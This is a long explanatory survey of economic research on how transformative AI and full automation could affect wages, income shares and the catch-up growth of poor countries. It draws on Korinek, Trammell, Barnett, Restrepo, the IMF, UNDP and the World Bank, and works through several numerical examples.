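*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models three scenarios for the United States up to 2030, which are not predictions. The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published the paper. Average wages rise in all three scenarios. In the most extreme, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and the average wage is 9.7 percent higher than it would be without AI. Wages are 34 percent higher in occupations such as construction but 11.5 percent lower in office and professional work. Output is 32 percent higher, so nearly all the extra income goes to owners of capital.

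These results leave out rapid progress in robotics, which full automation would require. They also assume that when the return on capital rises by 1 percent, people supply 3 percent more capital. By the paper's approximate formula, the average wage in the extreme scenario would fall if people supplied less than about 1 percent more.

Most people's pay could also fall while the average wage holds steady. In another version of their model, Korinek and Suh assume that each worker can handle tasks only up to a certain level of difficulty. Once machines can do everything a worker can do, that worker earns only what a unit of capital earns. The remaining workers become more valuable, but their number shrinks. If human ability has no upper limit, they could earn ever more while almost everyone else's pay collapsed.

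### How far wages would fall

In Korinek and Suh's main simulations, the wage falls 64 percent, from 1.40 units of output to 0.50. Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, calls their method of calculating the final wage "misguided". He says they choose a formula that fits today's economy, then let machines become perfect substitutes for workers while holding another parameter fixed. But the formula can be written in different ways, and holding a different parameter fixed gives a different final wage. Trammell reports that Korinek agreed there was no particular reason for their choice.

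The same problem appears if we change one number in their task model, how much a unit of capital would produce each year once machines could do everything. Korinek and Suh set it at 0.5. Each row below fits the same starting point, in which workers receive 66 percent of income, capital returns 16 percent a year before depreciation, and the elasticity between tasks is 0.5.

| Yearly output per unit of capital after full automation | Tasks machines can do at the start | Fall in wages | Growth afterwards, per year |
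|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 43% | 25% | 5.5% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 64% | 18% |
| 1 | 86% | 95% | 43% |

Data on wages and profits alone aren't enough to tell these rows apart. The size of the change is a guess, but its direction is certain in this model, because a worker who now earns more than a unit of capital ends up earning the same.

Trammell shows that even the direction of the effect on wages can change if robots need equipment too. A robot cook needs a kitchen, just as a human cook does. Firms then choose between buying more kitchens and buying more robot cooks, and human wages depend on how expensive a robot is compared with the equipment it uses.

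Suppose that a third of income goes to capital and that the average worker uses equipment worth $150,000. Firms will start building robots when one costs less than $300,000. At that price the robots have no effect on wages. If the price drops to an eighth of that, $37,500, while equipment costs the same as before, wages halve. But if equipment becomes cheaper at the same pace as robots, wages don't fall. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a survey by Trammell and Korinek (2023, revised 2025), has a similar formula that also allows for general improvements in technology. With the same one-third share, wages fall only if robots improve more than three times as fast as everything else.

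AI might also speed up research, and better technology raises the value of a worker's time. In one of Korinek and Suh's simulations, automated research restarts wage growth after wages collapse, and growth then accelerates without limit. They don't expect this to last, since resources would eventually run short.

### Barnett's case for wages below subsistence

That shortage of resources leads Matthew Barnett to a more pessimistic forecast. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), he argues that wages could fall below what a person needs to stay alive. He wrote this for the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research group where he used to work, and has since co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. In *Announcing Mechanize, Inc* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), the founders measure their potential market by the wages that people now earn, around $60 trillion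 a year. Dwarkesh Patel, Trammell's co-author on *Capital in the 22nd Century*, is an investor in Mechanize, according to the job site Welcome to the Jungle.

Barnett starts from the marginal product of labor, the output added by one more worker, which falls as more workers share the same land and equipment. An AGI that can do any job is in effect another worker, and companies could add AGIs as fast as they could make chips and robots. Unless something else grows as quickly, each additional worker, human or machine, will add less and less output.

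In the short run, the scarce input could be ordinary capital. The world's computing capacity doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would be a huge project. If the workforce grew a thousandfold, capital didn't grow at all, and a third of income went to capital, wages would fall by 90 percent, from $100 a day to $10. Someone who started at $10 a day would earn $1, a third of the World Bank's extreme poverty line.

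But this shortage of equipment would be temporary. It would earn enormous returns, so investors would want to build more of it, and AGIs could do the building. Barnett concedes that AGIs could also speed up research enough to raise wages for many years.

In the long run, he expects land, energy and other fixed resources to be the limits. Before the Industrial Revolution, population growth on limited farmland kept wages near subsistence. If wages fell lower, people died and labour became scarcer, which brought wages back up. AGIs would remove this floor, because the supply of workers would keep growing as long as a machine could earn its own running costs. A machine that never tired could probably run on less energy than a person needs.

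Machines could also compete with people for the land that grows food. If that land were worth more as a site for computers, food would become expensive. In a lecture published as *The economics of transformative AI*, Korinek likewise says there are many reasons to expect wages to fall faster than the price of energy, and food takes a lot of energy to produce.

Barnett thinks technology can't offset this forever. Productivity growth of 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. This is a good argument that progress will slow eventually, but not that it will slow within a century.

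He puts the chance that wages will crash below subsistence at roughly 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100 years. These odds are his own judgement rather than the output of a model. He also allows that laws protecting human workers, customers who prefer people, and managers who don't trust AI with important decisions could keep wages up. He accepts that people would still have a comparative advantage in some kinds of work, but this doesn't guarantee that the work would pay enough to live on.

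Barnett's argument is only about wages. He is broadly optimistic about human welfare, because people could live on investments, government payments or charity.

### Returns to scale

Trammell asks when full automation would lower wages. The answer depends partly on returns to scale, which describe how output changes when all workers and capital increase in the same proportion. Returns to scale are constant if doubling both doubles output, decreasing if output less than doubles, and increasing if it more than doubles.

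The simple argument for constant returns is that a second Earth, with the same people, machines and land, would double total output. But nobody can copy the land. If only workers and machines double, each has half as much land, so output less than doubles. On the other hand, a larger economy lets people specialise more, which pushes towards increasing returns.

Whether wages fall also depends on how easily machines can replace workers. Trammell's table assumes that capital becomes very plentiful and that technology making workers themselves more productive does not improve.

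| Returns to scale | Machines replace workers easily but not perfectly | Machines are perfect substitutes for workers |
|---|---|---|
| Decreasing | Undetermined | Wages fall |
| Constant | Wages rise | Undetermined |
| Increasing | Wages rise | Wages rise |

The earlier example assumed constant returns and imperfect substitution between workers and machines. Wages rose sixfold in it, even as labour's share fell from 60 percent to 10, because each machine still made workers a little more productive and there were many machines.

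If machines are perfect substitutes for workers and returns to scale are constant, adding more machines doesn't change the wage. It stays at the level it had reached when machines became perfect substitutes, which could be high or low. This happens in Korinek and Suh's model once the economy passes the threshold, which is why the choice of one parameter matters so much there.

Wages are certain to fall only if machines are perfect substitutes for workers and production has decreasing returns. Barnett assumes both. Trammell thinks many people reach the same conclusion without noticing that they need the second assumption. They ask why anyone would pay them a decent wage if a robot could do the job for a kilowatt-hour of electricity. But if a kilowatt-hour could do a day's work, it would be worth a day's work, and electricity would be expensive. Robots that entered only one occupation would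 still lower its wages, because its products would become cheaper relative to everything else. That effect disappears when robots enter every occupation.

### How much crowding would matter

Fixed resources are the main reason to expect decreasing returns, but according to Trammell and Korinek, owners of natural resources receive less than 5 percent of income, and their share isn't noticeably rising.

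Suppose the share stays at 5 percent, machine labour multiplies the workforce a thousandfold, capital grows by the same factor, and technology doesn't change. Output then grows by a factor of 1,000^0.95, or 708. Output per worker falls to 1,000^−0.05, or 0.71, times its old level. Since workers' share of income hasn't changed, the wage also falls by 29 percent, so someone who earned $100 a day would earn $71.

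A 41 percent improvement in technology would make up for this fall in wages, and at 1 percent a year that would take about 35 years. For crowding alone to push the wage from $100 a day to $3, the workforce would have to grow by a factor of more than 10³⁰. Today's resource share is therefore not enough to support Barnett's forecast.

Wages could fall if resources are hard to replace. The calculation above assumes that producers can substitute machines and labour for land or energy easily enough to keep the resource share of income at 5 percent, which means an elasticity of substitution of 1. If the elasticity is lower, resources become the bottleneck, their owners collect a growing share of income, and the same thousandfold expansion gives very different results.

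| Elasticity between resources and everything else | Resource owners' share afterwards | Fall in wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 43% |
| 0.7 | 50% | 89% |
| 0.5 | 98% | 99.96% |

With an elasticity of 0.5, the $100 wage would fall to about 4 cents. In that case output could never grow more than twentyfold, no matter how many machines there were, and landowners would be the new rich.

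Trammell and Korinek think such a hard limit is unlikely to matter in the foreseeable future. People use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth, and the metals used in electronics are widespread in the crust, though in low concentrations. But in a thousandfold expansion, energy use could take up to a fifth of that sunlight if it grew by the same factor. Nobody has observed how easily producers could replace resources at that scale, so the 29 percent figure is less reliable than the 11 percent that the same formula gives for a tenfold expansion.

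Limited resources could also hurt workers by discouraging investment. In Korinek and Suh's steady-automation scenario, wages grow forever. When they add a fixed resource that receives 10 percent of income, wages peak after about 10 years, and workers stop being scarce after 25. As machines multiply, each new one has less land or energy to work with and earns less, so people stop adding more. Automation continues and eventually outpaces investment.

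### When robots draw capital away from workers

Trammell's table assumes that all capital is the same. Trammell points out that economists often overlook this assumption, and that without it wages can fall even under constant returns and imperfect substitution, the case in which the table shows them rising.

He imagines two ways of producing goods. Automatic factories need only capital, while workshops use people and equipment. Investors put their money wherever it earns more. If the robots in the factories improve, investors will stop equipping workshops until the few that remain earn as high a return as the factories. The workshops' workers then have fewer tools and produce less.

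If capital receives a third of the workshops' income and robots become four times as productive, each worker ends up with an eighth as much equipment and half the wage. If robots become a hundred times as productive, the wage falls by 90 percent, and it approaches zero as robots keep improving. Some economists, including Pascual Restrepo, argue that total wages have a floor.

Trammell and Korinek call robots that draw capital away from the workshops in this way "labor-depleting". With the same one-third share, wages would still rise if technology in the workshops improved more than half as fast as the robots. That depends partly on business decisions. A company that can sell better robots to automatic factories, which have almost all the capital, has little reason to spend its research budget on better tools for people.

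## The case that poor countries would stop catching up

Trammell and Patel expect full automation to slow or end catch-up growth, in which poorer countries grow faster than richer ones by adopting equipment and methods that already exist. They write that the poorest countries have grown faster on average than the richest for about 75 years. In Chancel and Piketty's ratio, the gap starts to narrow later, around 1980. Growth in East and South Asia explains most of the fall in extreme poverty since 1990, so an end to catch-up growth would affect poverty as well as inequality.

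### How catch-up growth works

A country that already uses the best technology can raise output per worker only by inventing something better. A poor country can import what others have invented, and it has plenty of workers who would produce far more with better equipment. Catching up this way is difficult, though, because it takes suitable schools and institutions.

Suppose two countries use the same methods, a third of income goes to capital, and the poorer country has an eighth as much equipment per worker. The poorer country then produces half as much per worker, but an extra machine adds four times as much output there as in the richer country. That high return attracts investment, and wages rise as equipment accumulates.

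If machines needed no workers, an extra machine would add the same output in a rich or a poor country, and the poor country's workers would no longer attract investment. Nearly all income would come from capital, so a country with an eighth of the other's capital per person would have an eighth of its income per person, rather than half, as before. If both countries saved the same fraction of their income, that gap would stay the same. Trammell and Patel conclude that, to a first approximation, countries' relative incomes per person would stay proportional to their initial capital per person.

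In this argument, income depends on who owns the capital, wherever it is located. If a poor country filled up with foreign-owned robot factories, its output would soar, but its people's income would hardly change unless the government taxed the factories.

Countries with the right natural resources might still catch up. American firms are building data centres in the Gulf states for their oil, not their workers. But resource owners receive only about 5 percent of the world's income, so even if the poorest countries owned all the world's natural resources, they would not get much more than that for a long time. Foreigners also own many of the resources in poor countries, including about half of those in South Africa. Resource owners would gain much more if land or energy became the bottleneck, as Barnett expects.

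Catch-up growth has already faltered for reasons other than AI. The World Bank expects average income in developing countries, excluding China and India, to remain lower relative to advanced economies than it was before the pandemic until after 2028, according to Newswav's *World Bank warns 2020s could become a 'lost decade'*.

### Exporters of cheap labour and raw materials

Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), whom Trammell and Patel credit with the main idea, argue in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* that poor countries could lose well before full automation. Their argument depends on the terms of trade, the price of what a country sells abroad relative to the price of what it buys. A country that exports clothing and imports food gets poorer when the price of clothing falls, even if its factories work as well as before.

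In one model of labour-saving technology, a poor country has only labour. Advanced economies combine its products with capital to make consumer goods, and trade some of those goods for the products. A new technology then lets capital do some of the workers' tasks. Firms adopt it because it raises output, but it also cuts labour's share of that output.

Suppose labour's share falls from two-thirds to a half. One unit of capital per worker is the amount at which the new technology breaks even. The formula gives these results:

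| Capital per worker in the world | Change in world output | Change in the poor country's income |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +12% | −16% |
| 5 | +31% | −2% |
| 10 | +47% | +10% |

In the model, the poor country loses when capital is fairly scarce and gains when it is plentiful. Nobody can measure real economies in the model's units, so the result shows that such a loss is possible but not how likely it is.

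Losses could also be temporary, since investment can catch up and raise wages again. If labour is the only input that people can't accumulate, workers end up better off in the long run. But Korinek and Stiglitz point out that all the gains might go to skilled workers, or to owners of land and other scarce resources. Unskilled workers, who make up most of the workforce in poor countries, could then lose permanently. In a textile-exporting country where people already live close to subsistence and depend on imported food, a fall in textile prices could push them below subsistence.

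Technology that saves natural resources could similarly hurt the countries that export them. For example, AI might reduce the world's need for oil by making transport networks more efficient. Oil exporters would then have less money to import food, and their old development problems would remain. Korinek and Stiglitz acknowledged that data centres use a lot of energy but expected total demand for energy and resources to fall. That looks less certain now, because the International Energy Agency, cited by UNDP, projects that data centres' electricity use will nearly triple by 2030.

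AI also tends to concentrate profits in a few firms. Developing a system costs a lot, but serving one more customer costs almost nothing, so a single firm can supply a large part of the world. Firms with many customers also collect more data, which helps them improve their systems. Korinek and Stiglitz fear that a few "superstar countries" would collect most of the profits and that others would struggle to copy the technology. Governments of rich countries used to pay for much basic research, and anyone could use the results, but private firms might keep AI research secret.

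When a technology creates winners and losers in the same country, the government can tax the winners and compensate the losers. But in the first row of the table, the poor country's total income falls by 16 percent. Even if its government divided that income equally, the average person would be 16 percent poorer. The winners live abroad, where that government can't tax them. Korinek, Schindler and Stiglitz (2021), in *Technological Progress, Artificial Intelligence, and Inclusive Growth*, describe today's transfers between countries as "voluntary and limited".

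Korinek and Stiglitz don't claim that all this will happen. They think even a 10 percent chance of strongly labour-saving technology would justify preparing for it, and they don't consider the chance low. They also don't expect every developing country to lose. China, for example, no longer depends on cheap labour and may be among the winners.

### Robots go where wages are high

Alonso, Berg and colleagues (2020) quantify a similar argument in *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?*, a working paper for the International Monetary Fund (IMF). They model a rich and a poor economy that produce with labour, ordinary capital and "robots", which stand for AI and all related technology. The economies differ only in general productivity, which makes the rich one 15 times richer per person. Income from robots is initially 4 percent of the rich economy's total, and robots then become twice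 as productive in both economies.

Firms use more robots where wages are higher. If the elasticity of substitution between robots and workers is 3, a country with ten times the wage uses a thousand times as many robots per worker. The poor economy therefore has almost no robots to improve. Solving the equations for the long run gives these results:

| Elasticity between robots and workers | Rise in output per person, rich economy | Rise in output per person, poor economy | Income gap afterwards |
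|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 15 to 1 |
| 2 | 15% | 0.9% | 17 to 1 |
| 3 | 39% | 0.15% | 21 to 1 |

The poor economy doesn't get poorer in this version of the model, but it gains almost nothing. If robots can replace only unskilled workers, the rich economy's gain at an elasticity of 3 shrinks from 39 to 23 percent.

The gap could become much larger if robots improved further. With an elasticity of 3, the rich economy could grow indefinitely just by building more robots once they were four times as productive as at the start. The poor economy on its own would need robots 55 times as productive to do the same.

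The transition can be painful. If money can cross borders, savers in the poor economy invest in the rich one, where returns have risen. With an elasticity of 3, output in the poor economy falls for a time. Wages fall in both economies, but further and for longer in the poor one. Eventually, interest from abroad lets the poor economy consume more than it produces. Its government could avoid most of the slump by keeping money from leaving, but the economy would then lose almost all of the long-run gain in consumption.

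Alonso and colleagues also consider a version of their model with two goods, in which robots replace only unskilled workers. Unskilled workers are 98 percent of the workforce in the poor economy and 70 percent in the rich one, so the poor economy specialises in the good that needs more unskilled labour. Better robots make that good cheaper. If robots replace unskilled workers easily enough, output in the poor economy falls permanently. Some production also moves to the rich economy.

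That last result depends on which workers the machines replace. If robots replaced skilled workers instead, the price of the poor economy's good would rise. Today's generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code, mostly affects office and professional work. That is more favourable than the model's assumption for a country that exports clothing, but not for one that exports office work.

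The elasticity also matters a great deal, and there is little evidence on it. Across 43 countries in 2010, a 1 percent higher wage went with about 1.65 percent more industrial robots per worker. From this and similar data, Alonso and colleagues infer an elasticity between 1.5 and 3, but they call the estimate rough, and industrial robots are only a small part of the technology they want to describe. A country doesn't have to be rich to automate quickly. Middle-income countries raised their share of the world's industrial robots from about 5 percent in 2010 to almost 24 percent in 2016, mainly because of China.

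### Estimates for today's AI

More recent IMF work looks at generative AI over ten years instead of full automation. Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, assume that a country's productivity gain depends on how much of its work AI could affect, how well prepared the country is, and whether it has access to the technology. They estimate how much higher output would be after ten years, with one optimistic and one cautious assumption about productivity:

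| Country group | Optimistic | Cautious |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.4% | 1.8% |
| European Union and Switzerland | 4.4% | 1.5% |
| China | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| Emerging economies in Latin America, the Middle East, Africa and nearby regions | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| Other emerging economies, mostly in Asia | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| Low-income countries | 2.7% | 0.9% |

Every group gains in this forecast, so it implies wider gaps but not greater poverty. The gaps also widen slowly. In the optimistic case, American output rises by about 2.6 percent relative to output in low-income countries over the decade, or roughly a quarter of a percentage point a year. If Chancel and Piketty's ratio between rich and poor countries rose by that much, it would go from about 9 to 9.2, compared with more than 20 in 1980.

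Poor countries gain less partly because many of their people do farm or manual work, which generative AI affects little. AI could strongly affect up to 60 percent of jobs in advanced economies, compared with 26 percent in low-income countries. Poor countries are also less prepared for AI. On an IMF index of digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation, the United States scores 0.77 and Nigeria 0.34. If every poorer country became as well prepared as the best one in its group, the gap in gains would shrink but not close. If poorer countries other than China had only limited access to AI technology, their gains would fall by about one percentage point, and the United States would gain more than three times as much as low-income countries.

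The model leaves out unemployment and how the gains are divided within each country. It also assumes that the gains are proportional to the amount of work AI can affect. If AI helped poor countries mainly by supplying expertise they lack, this assumption would understate their gains.

Other research finds that rich countries would benefit first. *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies*, published by the Bank for International Settlements, compares 16 industries in 56 economies and concludes that generative AI is likely to widen income gaps in the short run. Che, Xin and Yoshida (2026), in *AI and Economic Divergence in Asia*, expect advanced economies, which are better prepared, to adopt AI earlier. In their model, the resulting divergence is temporary but could last a long time.

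The poorest countries have little money to prepare for AI. World Bank economists say these countries are entering the AI period with heavy debts and weak investment after years of stalled development (Axios, *Poorest countries aren't set up to benefit from AI productivity*, 2026).

### UNDP's evidence from Asia and the Pacific

In *The Next Great Divergence*, UNDP argues that AI could widen the gaps between countries, which have been narrowing. The title refers to the nineteenth century, when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest. The report concentrates on Asia and the Pacific, which has over 55 percent of the world's people and more than half of its AI users. Income per person in the region's richest country is about 200 times that in its poorest.

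Using AI requires skills and equipment that many people in the region lack. Only a quarter of city dwellers and less than a fifth of rural people can do basic work in a spreadsheet. In South Asia, women are up to 40 percent less likely than men to own a smartphone. China holds nearly 70 percent of the world's AI patents, according to UNDP's *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025).

According to UNDP, poorer countries face a capability gap, which keeps them from getting the benefits of AI, and a vulnerability gap, which makes its harms worse for them. For example, rich countries can pay to retrain people who lose their jobs, but Viet Nam and the Philippines have less money for this. A country could therefore lose jobs to AI before gaining much from it.

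Call centres are an example of this danger. India and the Philippines sell office services to companies in rich countries, much as other poor countries sell clothing. If a company can answer its customers with AI, it no longer needs to buy the service abroad. UNDP lists call-centre work among the jobs most exposed to automation. It expects AI to both help online freelancers and compete with them.

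Exposure measures which tasks AI could do, so it doesn't show how many jobs have been lost. Demand for new skills is easier to observe. According to an Asian Development Bank report covered by TechNode Global, employers in Singapore and South Korea advertise more jobs that need AI skills than employers in India, Malaysia and the Philippines, and demand in the first two countries is growing faster. If that continues, the countries most likely to lose outsourced office work will also be slow to create jobs to replace it.

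UNDP warns that gaps between countries could grow if governments manage AI badly, and it thinks the forces pulling countries apart are likely to be stronger than those bringing them together. Its warning concerns AI as countries are adopting it now and does not assume full automation. Philip Schellekens, its chief economist for the region, began a presentation of the report with a caution about forecasting, citing Thomas Edison's prediction that films would replace books.

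UNDP is also much more optimistic about growth than the IMF. It says AI could add about 2 percentage points a year to growth in Asia and the Pacific, which would raise output by about 22 percent over ten years. That is seven times the IMF's optimistic figure for emerging economies in Asia. These estimates are so far apart that it is hard to know how fast poor countries would grow with AI, let alone how much faster rich ones would.

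### How AI could help poor countries catch up

The World Bank is more hopeful. In *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026), it says AI could let developing countries achieve in a decade what might otherwise take a century. Governments would need to act quickly to improve electricity, internet access, skills and institutions, and weaknesses in these areas have held back catch-up growth in the past.

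The best argument for optimism is that expert advice is worth most where there are few experts. UNDP suggests that AI could tutor pupils, translate lessons, screen people for diseases where there are no specialists, and help farmers identify crop pests. AI would then substitute for the skilled labour that poor countries lack and make their plentiful unskilled labour more productive. Poor countries could gain more than rich ones, as Alonso and colleagues say could happen if robots replaced skilled workers.

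So far the evidence for large gains is weak. UNDP puts the productivity gain from AI below 1 percent in farming, compared with 3 to 5 percent in finance, and in poor countries farming employs far more people than finance. Its examples of success in public services include a system in Bangkok that has handled nearly 600,000 reports from residents, and one in Singapore that cut paperwork for new parents from 120 minutes to 15. These show that governments can use AI well, but Singapore is one of the richest countries in the world, and neither example measures an effect on poor people's incomes.

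According to the World Bank, generative AI is over three times as likely to threaten a job in a high-income country as one in a low- or middle-income country. A poor farmer is therefore less likely to lose work to AI for now, but also gets less help from it. Lower exposure to AI would offer little protection under full automation, because robots could then do the farm work too.

Poor countries also don't have to build AI systems themselves. Cerutti and colleagues note that the Chinese company DeepSeek built an advanced model with reportedly less computing power than its rivals used. Many developers, including DeepSeek, publish models that anyone can download and run. Poor countries have skipped a stage of development before. Kenya's M-Pesa, for example, let people send money, save and borrow by mobile phone in places that had never had a bank branch.

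But countries need more than access to AI. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) says that developing countries don't need trillion-dollar models but must adapt imported models to local languages and institutions. Imam and Temple (2026), in *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide*, are especially concerned about countries whose people have too little education to absorb new technology. They recommend AI that is easier to learn and introduce, since better access alone may not be enough.

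Free models would help poor countries even less under full automation. They could give every country the knowledge to automate, but a country would still need chips, robots and power stations, and whoever owned those would get the income. Economists who accept Trammell and Patel's argument therefore advise poor countries to buy a share of the world's capital while their people still earn wages.

In a June 2026 podcast, Patel asked Trammell and the economist Alex Imas what countries such as India and Nigeria should do. Trammell would prioritize investing in companies worldwide, through a government fund or by helping citizens buy shares, but would also teach people to use AI. Patel doubted that a country with poor schools could succeed by retraining its workers. He repeated the essay's worry that the biggest gains would go to private companies, but Trammell thought ordinary investors could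 still buy most of the market.

Imas thought the answer depends on whether AI turns out like electricity, which mostly benefited its users, or like social media, whose platforms kept most of the profits. If open models stayed six to nine months behind the best ones, every country would soon have AGI, and companies everywhere would share the gains. A poor country could then buy shares in the whole market without guessing which AI company would win.

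If returns on capital were very high, even a small investment could prevent extreme poverty, though the gap with rich countries might stay as wide as ever. At a return of 30 percent a year, $3,650 of capital per person would yield $3 a day, the World Bank's poverty line. At 5 percent, it would take $21,900 per person. These are averages, so the poor would benefit only if they owned some of the capital or the government shared out the income.

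## The case that human work would keep its value

Even if machines could do every job, employers would have a reason to pay people as long as machine time was scarce. Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale University who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, builds a theory of wages on this idea in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). He assumes that AGI exists and that compute, the computing capacity that runs AI systems, grows without limit. He counts energy and the machines that AI controls as compute, so his theory covers physical work too.

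### Wages at the price of compute

Restrepo divides work into bottleneck work and supplementary work. His examples of bottleneck work include feeding people, producing energy and advancing science. Output can't grow without limit unless this work also expands or its price rises without limit. Supplementary work can stay the same size while the rest of the economy grows, without becoming ever more expensive. It might include the arts, hospitality, design, the work of judges and academic economics.

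In his model, machines eventually take part in all the bottleneck work. If people alone did some of it, their number would limit how much got done, and the price of that work would rise until compute became the cheaper way to do it. People might still work alongside the machines, and some supplementary work might stay entirely human.

Suppose it takes 10 units of compute to match an hour of an electrician's work, and each unit could instead produce $4 worth of something else. Nobody will pay her more than $40 an hour, because compute could do the job for that. If she charged less, firms using compute would save money by hiring her, and competition between them would push her wage up to $40. Restrepo concludes that people will do whichever job saves the most compute, and earn what that compute is worth.

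People earn less than that if they do supplementary work that is left entirely to humans. Machines could do this work, but so many people are available for it that using compute would be wasteful. Restrepo expects these jobs to be stable but their wages not to rise.

A general improvement in AI wouldn't lower the electrician's wage. If every kind of work took a tenth as much compute, one unit could do an hour of her work, but that unit would be worth $40 in other uses. Her wage would fall if AI improved faster at electrical work than at everything else.

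Since wages stop growing while compute and output keep growing, labour's share of income tends to zero. If we count each worker as the compute needed to replace them, labour's share can't exceed workers' share of total compute. Restrepo cites estimates that a brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second, while all the world's computers in 2023 could perform about 10²¹. Eight billion brains would then equal between 80,000 and 8 million times the 2023 capacity. If capacity doubled every two years, it would match them in 33 to 46 years. The shift could come much sooner if AI systems needed less compute than a brain to do the same work. Restrepo thinks capacity could eventually reach 10⁵⁴ operations a second, which would leave workers with almost none of the income.

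### A floor under total wages

Restrepo also proves that total wages can't fall below their pre-AGI level if people and compute are the only scarce inputs. The proof assumes constant returns to scale and competitive markets that allocate workers and compute to maximize total output.

Suppose the average worker produced and earned $100 a day before AGI, and the average wage afterwards was only $80. If 1,000 workers with the same mix of skills as the whole workforce worked apart from the rest of the economy, using only the old methods, they would produce $100,000 a day. This is because, under constant returns, a small copy of the old economy is as productive per person as the original. The rest of the economy would lose what they had added to it, which equals their wages, $80,000. Total output would therefore rise by $20,000. Competitive markets would already have used any such opportunity,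 so the average wage can't fall below $100.

The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin discuss the proof on their podcast, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?* Fradkin calls it ridiculous to suppose that people could abandon AI and rebuild their own economy, but the proof doesn't require anyone to do this. It requires only that markets make every profitable rearrangement. Benzell raises a more serious objection, that a powerful AI economy might use up the resources people would need to work in the old way.

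### Where the floor gives way

Land is an example of the problem. Suppose a worker using the old methods also needs a plot of land, and the $100 they produce each day is split into a $70 wage and $30 in rent. After AGI, a data centre would pay $90 a day for the same plot. Moving one worker and one plot back to the old methods would still produce $100, but the rest of the economy would lose the worker's new wage plus $90. The proof therefore guarantees a wage of only $10 a day. If the data centre would pay more than $100 a day for the plot, the proof guarantees nothing.

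Restrepo accepts that the argument fails when other resources are scarce, which is the case Barnett worries about. He thinks the damage would be limited because AGI would also help expand the supply of land and energy. He also argues that the total of wages and rents still couldn't fall, and that people own the land as well as their labour. This is true of people as a group, but it would not help a worker who owns no land.

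Equipment can cause the same trouble. Benzell fears that investors will build robots instead of tools for people, as in Trammell's example of the workshops that lose their equipment to automatic factories. Restrepo's wage floor is also lower than it sounds, because he compares wages after AGI with wages in an economy that has no compute, while today's workers already depend on a great deal of machinery. In Korinek and Suh's example, wages fell back to their level before any automation, so workers lost most of their peak pay even though the floor held.

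The floor applies to the average wage, so it does not protect any particular worker. If half of all workers earn $160 a day and the other half $40, the average is $100. If AGI changed these wages to $10 and $200 respectively, the average would rise to $105. The proof works only for a group with the same mix of skills as the whole workforce. A thousand translators could not reproduce the old economy by themselves, so the proof does not guarantee that their wages would hold up.

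The proof is a good answer to the claim that AGI must make human labour worthless, but it can't rule out poverty among people who have only their labour to sell. In response to it, Benzell raised his estimate of the chance that average real wages would be higher a century after AGI only from 70 to 71 percent.

### Gradual and sudden losses

How workers would fare on the way to AGI depends on whether compute or know-how limits automation. Suppose a translator can translate manuals, draft contracts in two languages and interpret in court, and machines need the least compute for the manuals and the most for the court work.

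If compute is the limit, firms already know how to automate all three tasks but can't yet afford to. Machines take over the manuals once compute becomes cheap enough. Translators gradually move to the other tasks, and their pay slips for a while. The same happens later with contracts. Machines start interpreting in court only when interpreters' wages have reached the cost of the compute that could replace them, so their pay doesn't drop suddenly. Restrepo shows that total wages rise throughout such a transition.

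If know-how is what limits automation, compute is plentiful and firms automate a task as soon as someone works out how. Court interpreters might earn far more than the compute to do their work would cost, because everyone needs the work and only people can do it. As soon as AI can do it, their pay falls to the cost of the compute, and they have no other task to move to. Meanwhile, people whose work AI still can't do may earn very high wages. Total wages can also drop suddenly during this transition.

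Restrepo expects the real path could mix the two. Some evidence suggests that compute is scarce now. Patel said in his June 2026 podcast that an H100, an older AI chip, cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, even though much better chips had come out since. Demand for compute from the most valuable uses, such as scientific research, could keep AI out of other jobs for a time. But high chip prices don't protect people whose work AI can't yet do at all, because their pay depends on when somebody finds a way for AI to do it.

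### Comparative advantage

A popular argument for optimism comes from the English economist David Ricardo, who explained why a country gains from trade even if its partner is better at producing everything. The same reasoning applies to people and machines.

Suppose that in an hour an AI system can answer 100 letters or design 10 gardens, while a person can answer one letter or design one garden. The AI is better at both, but in the time it takes to design a garden it could answer 10 letters, while the person could answer only one. Economists say the person has a comparative advantage in designing gardens. If the AI's owner pays the person the price of five letters for each garden, the owner gets gardens at half the cost and the person earns five times as much as by answering letters.

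Unless AI is better at everything by the same factor, some trade between people and AI will benefit both sides. Trammell's Forethought essay gives the example of Italians, who earn more than they would if they were the only people in the world.

The gain can be very small, though. The owner will never pay more than 10 letters for a garden, since the AI could design it by giving up 10 letters. If a letter sells for 10 cents, the person earns at most $1 an hour, whatever food and rent cost. The guarantee that people won't lose by trading also holds only if they could still work alone, and someone whose land now holds a data centre can't go back to farming it.

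Comparative advantage doesn't reserve any kind of work for people either. In his conference slides, Restrepo (*We Wont Be Missed*) imagines that AI makes bread and people make wine. As compute grows, bread becomes more plentiful but the supply of wine stays limited. Wine eventually becomes so valuable that it is worth using compute to make it too. Ricardo's theory allows for this, since a very large country can produce both goods when it trades with a small one. The large country's costs then set the prices. Here AI is the large country, so people earn what the compute to do their work would cost.

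### Jobs that did not exist before

After earlier waves of automation, many workers found jobs that had not existed before. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo modelled this in *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018). In their model, machines take over old tasks while inventors create new, more complex ones that at first only people can do. If both happen at the same pace, labour's share of income stays steady. The process can also correct itself, because when automation makes labour cheap, inventing new tasks for people becomes more profitable.

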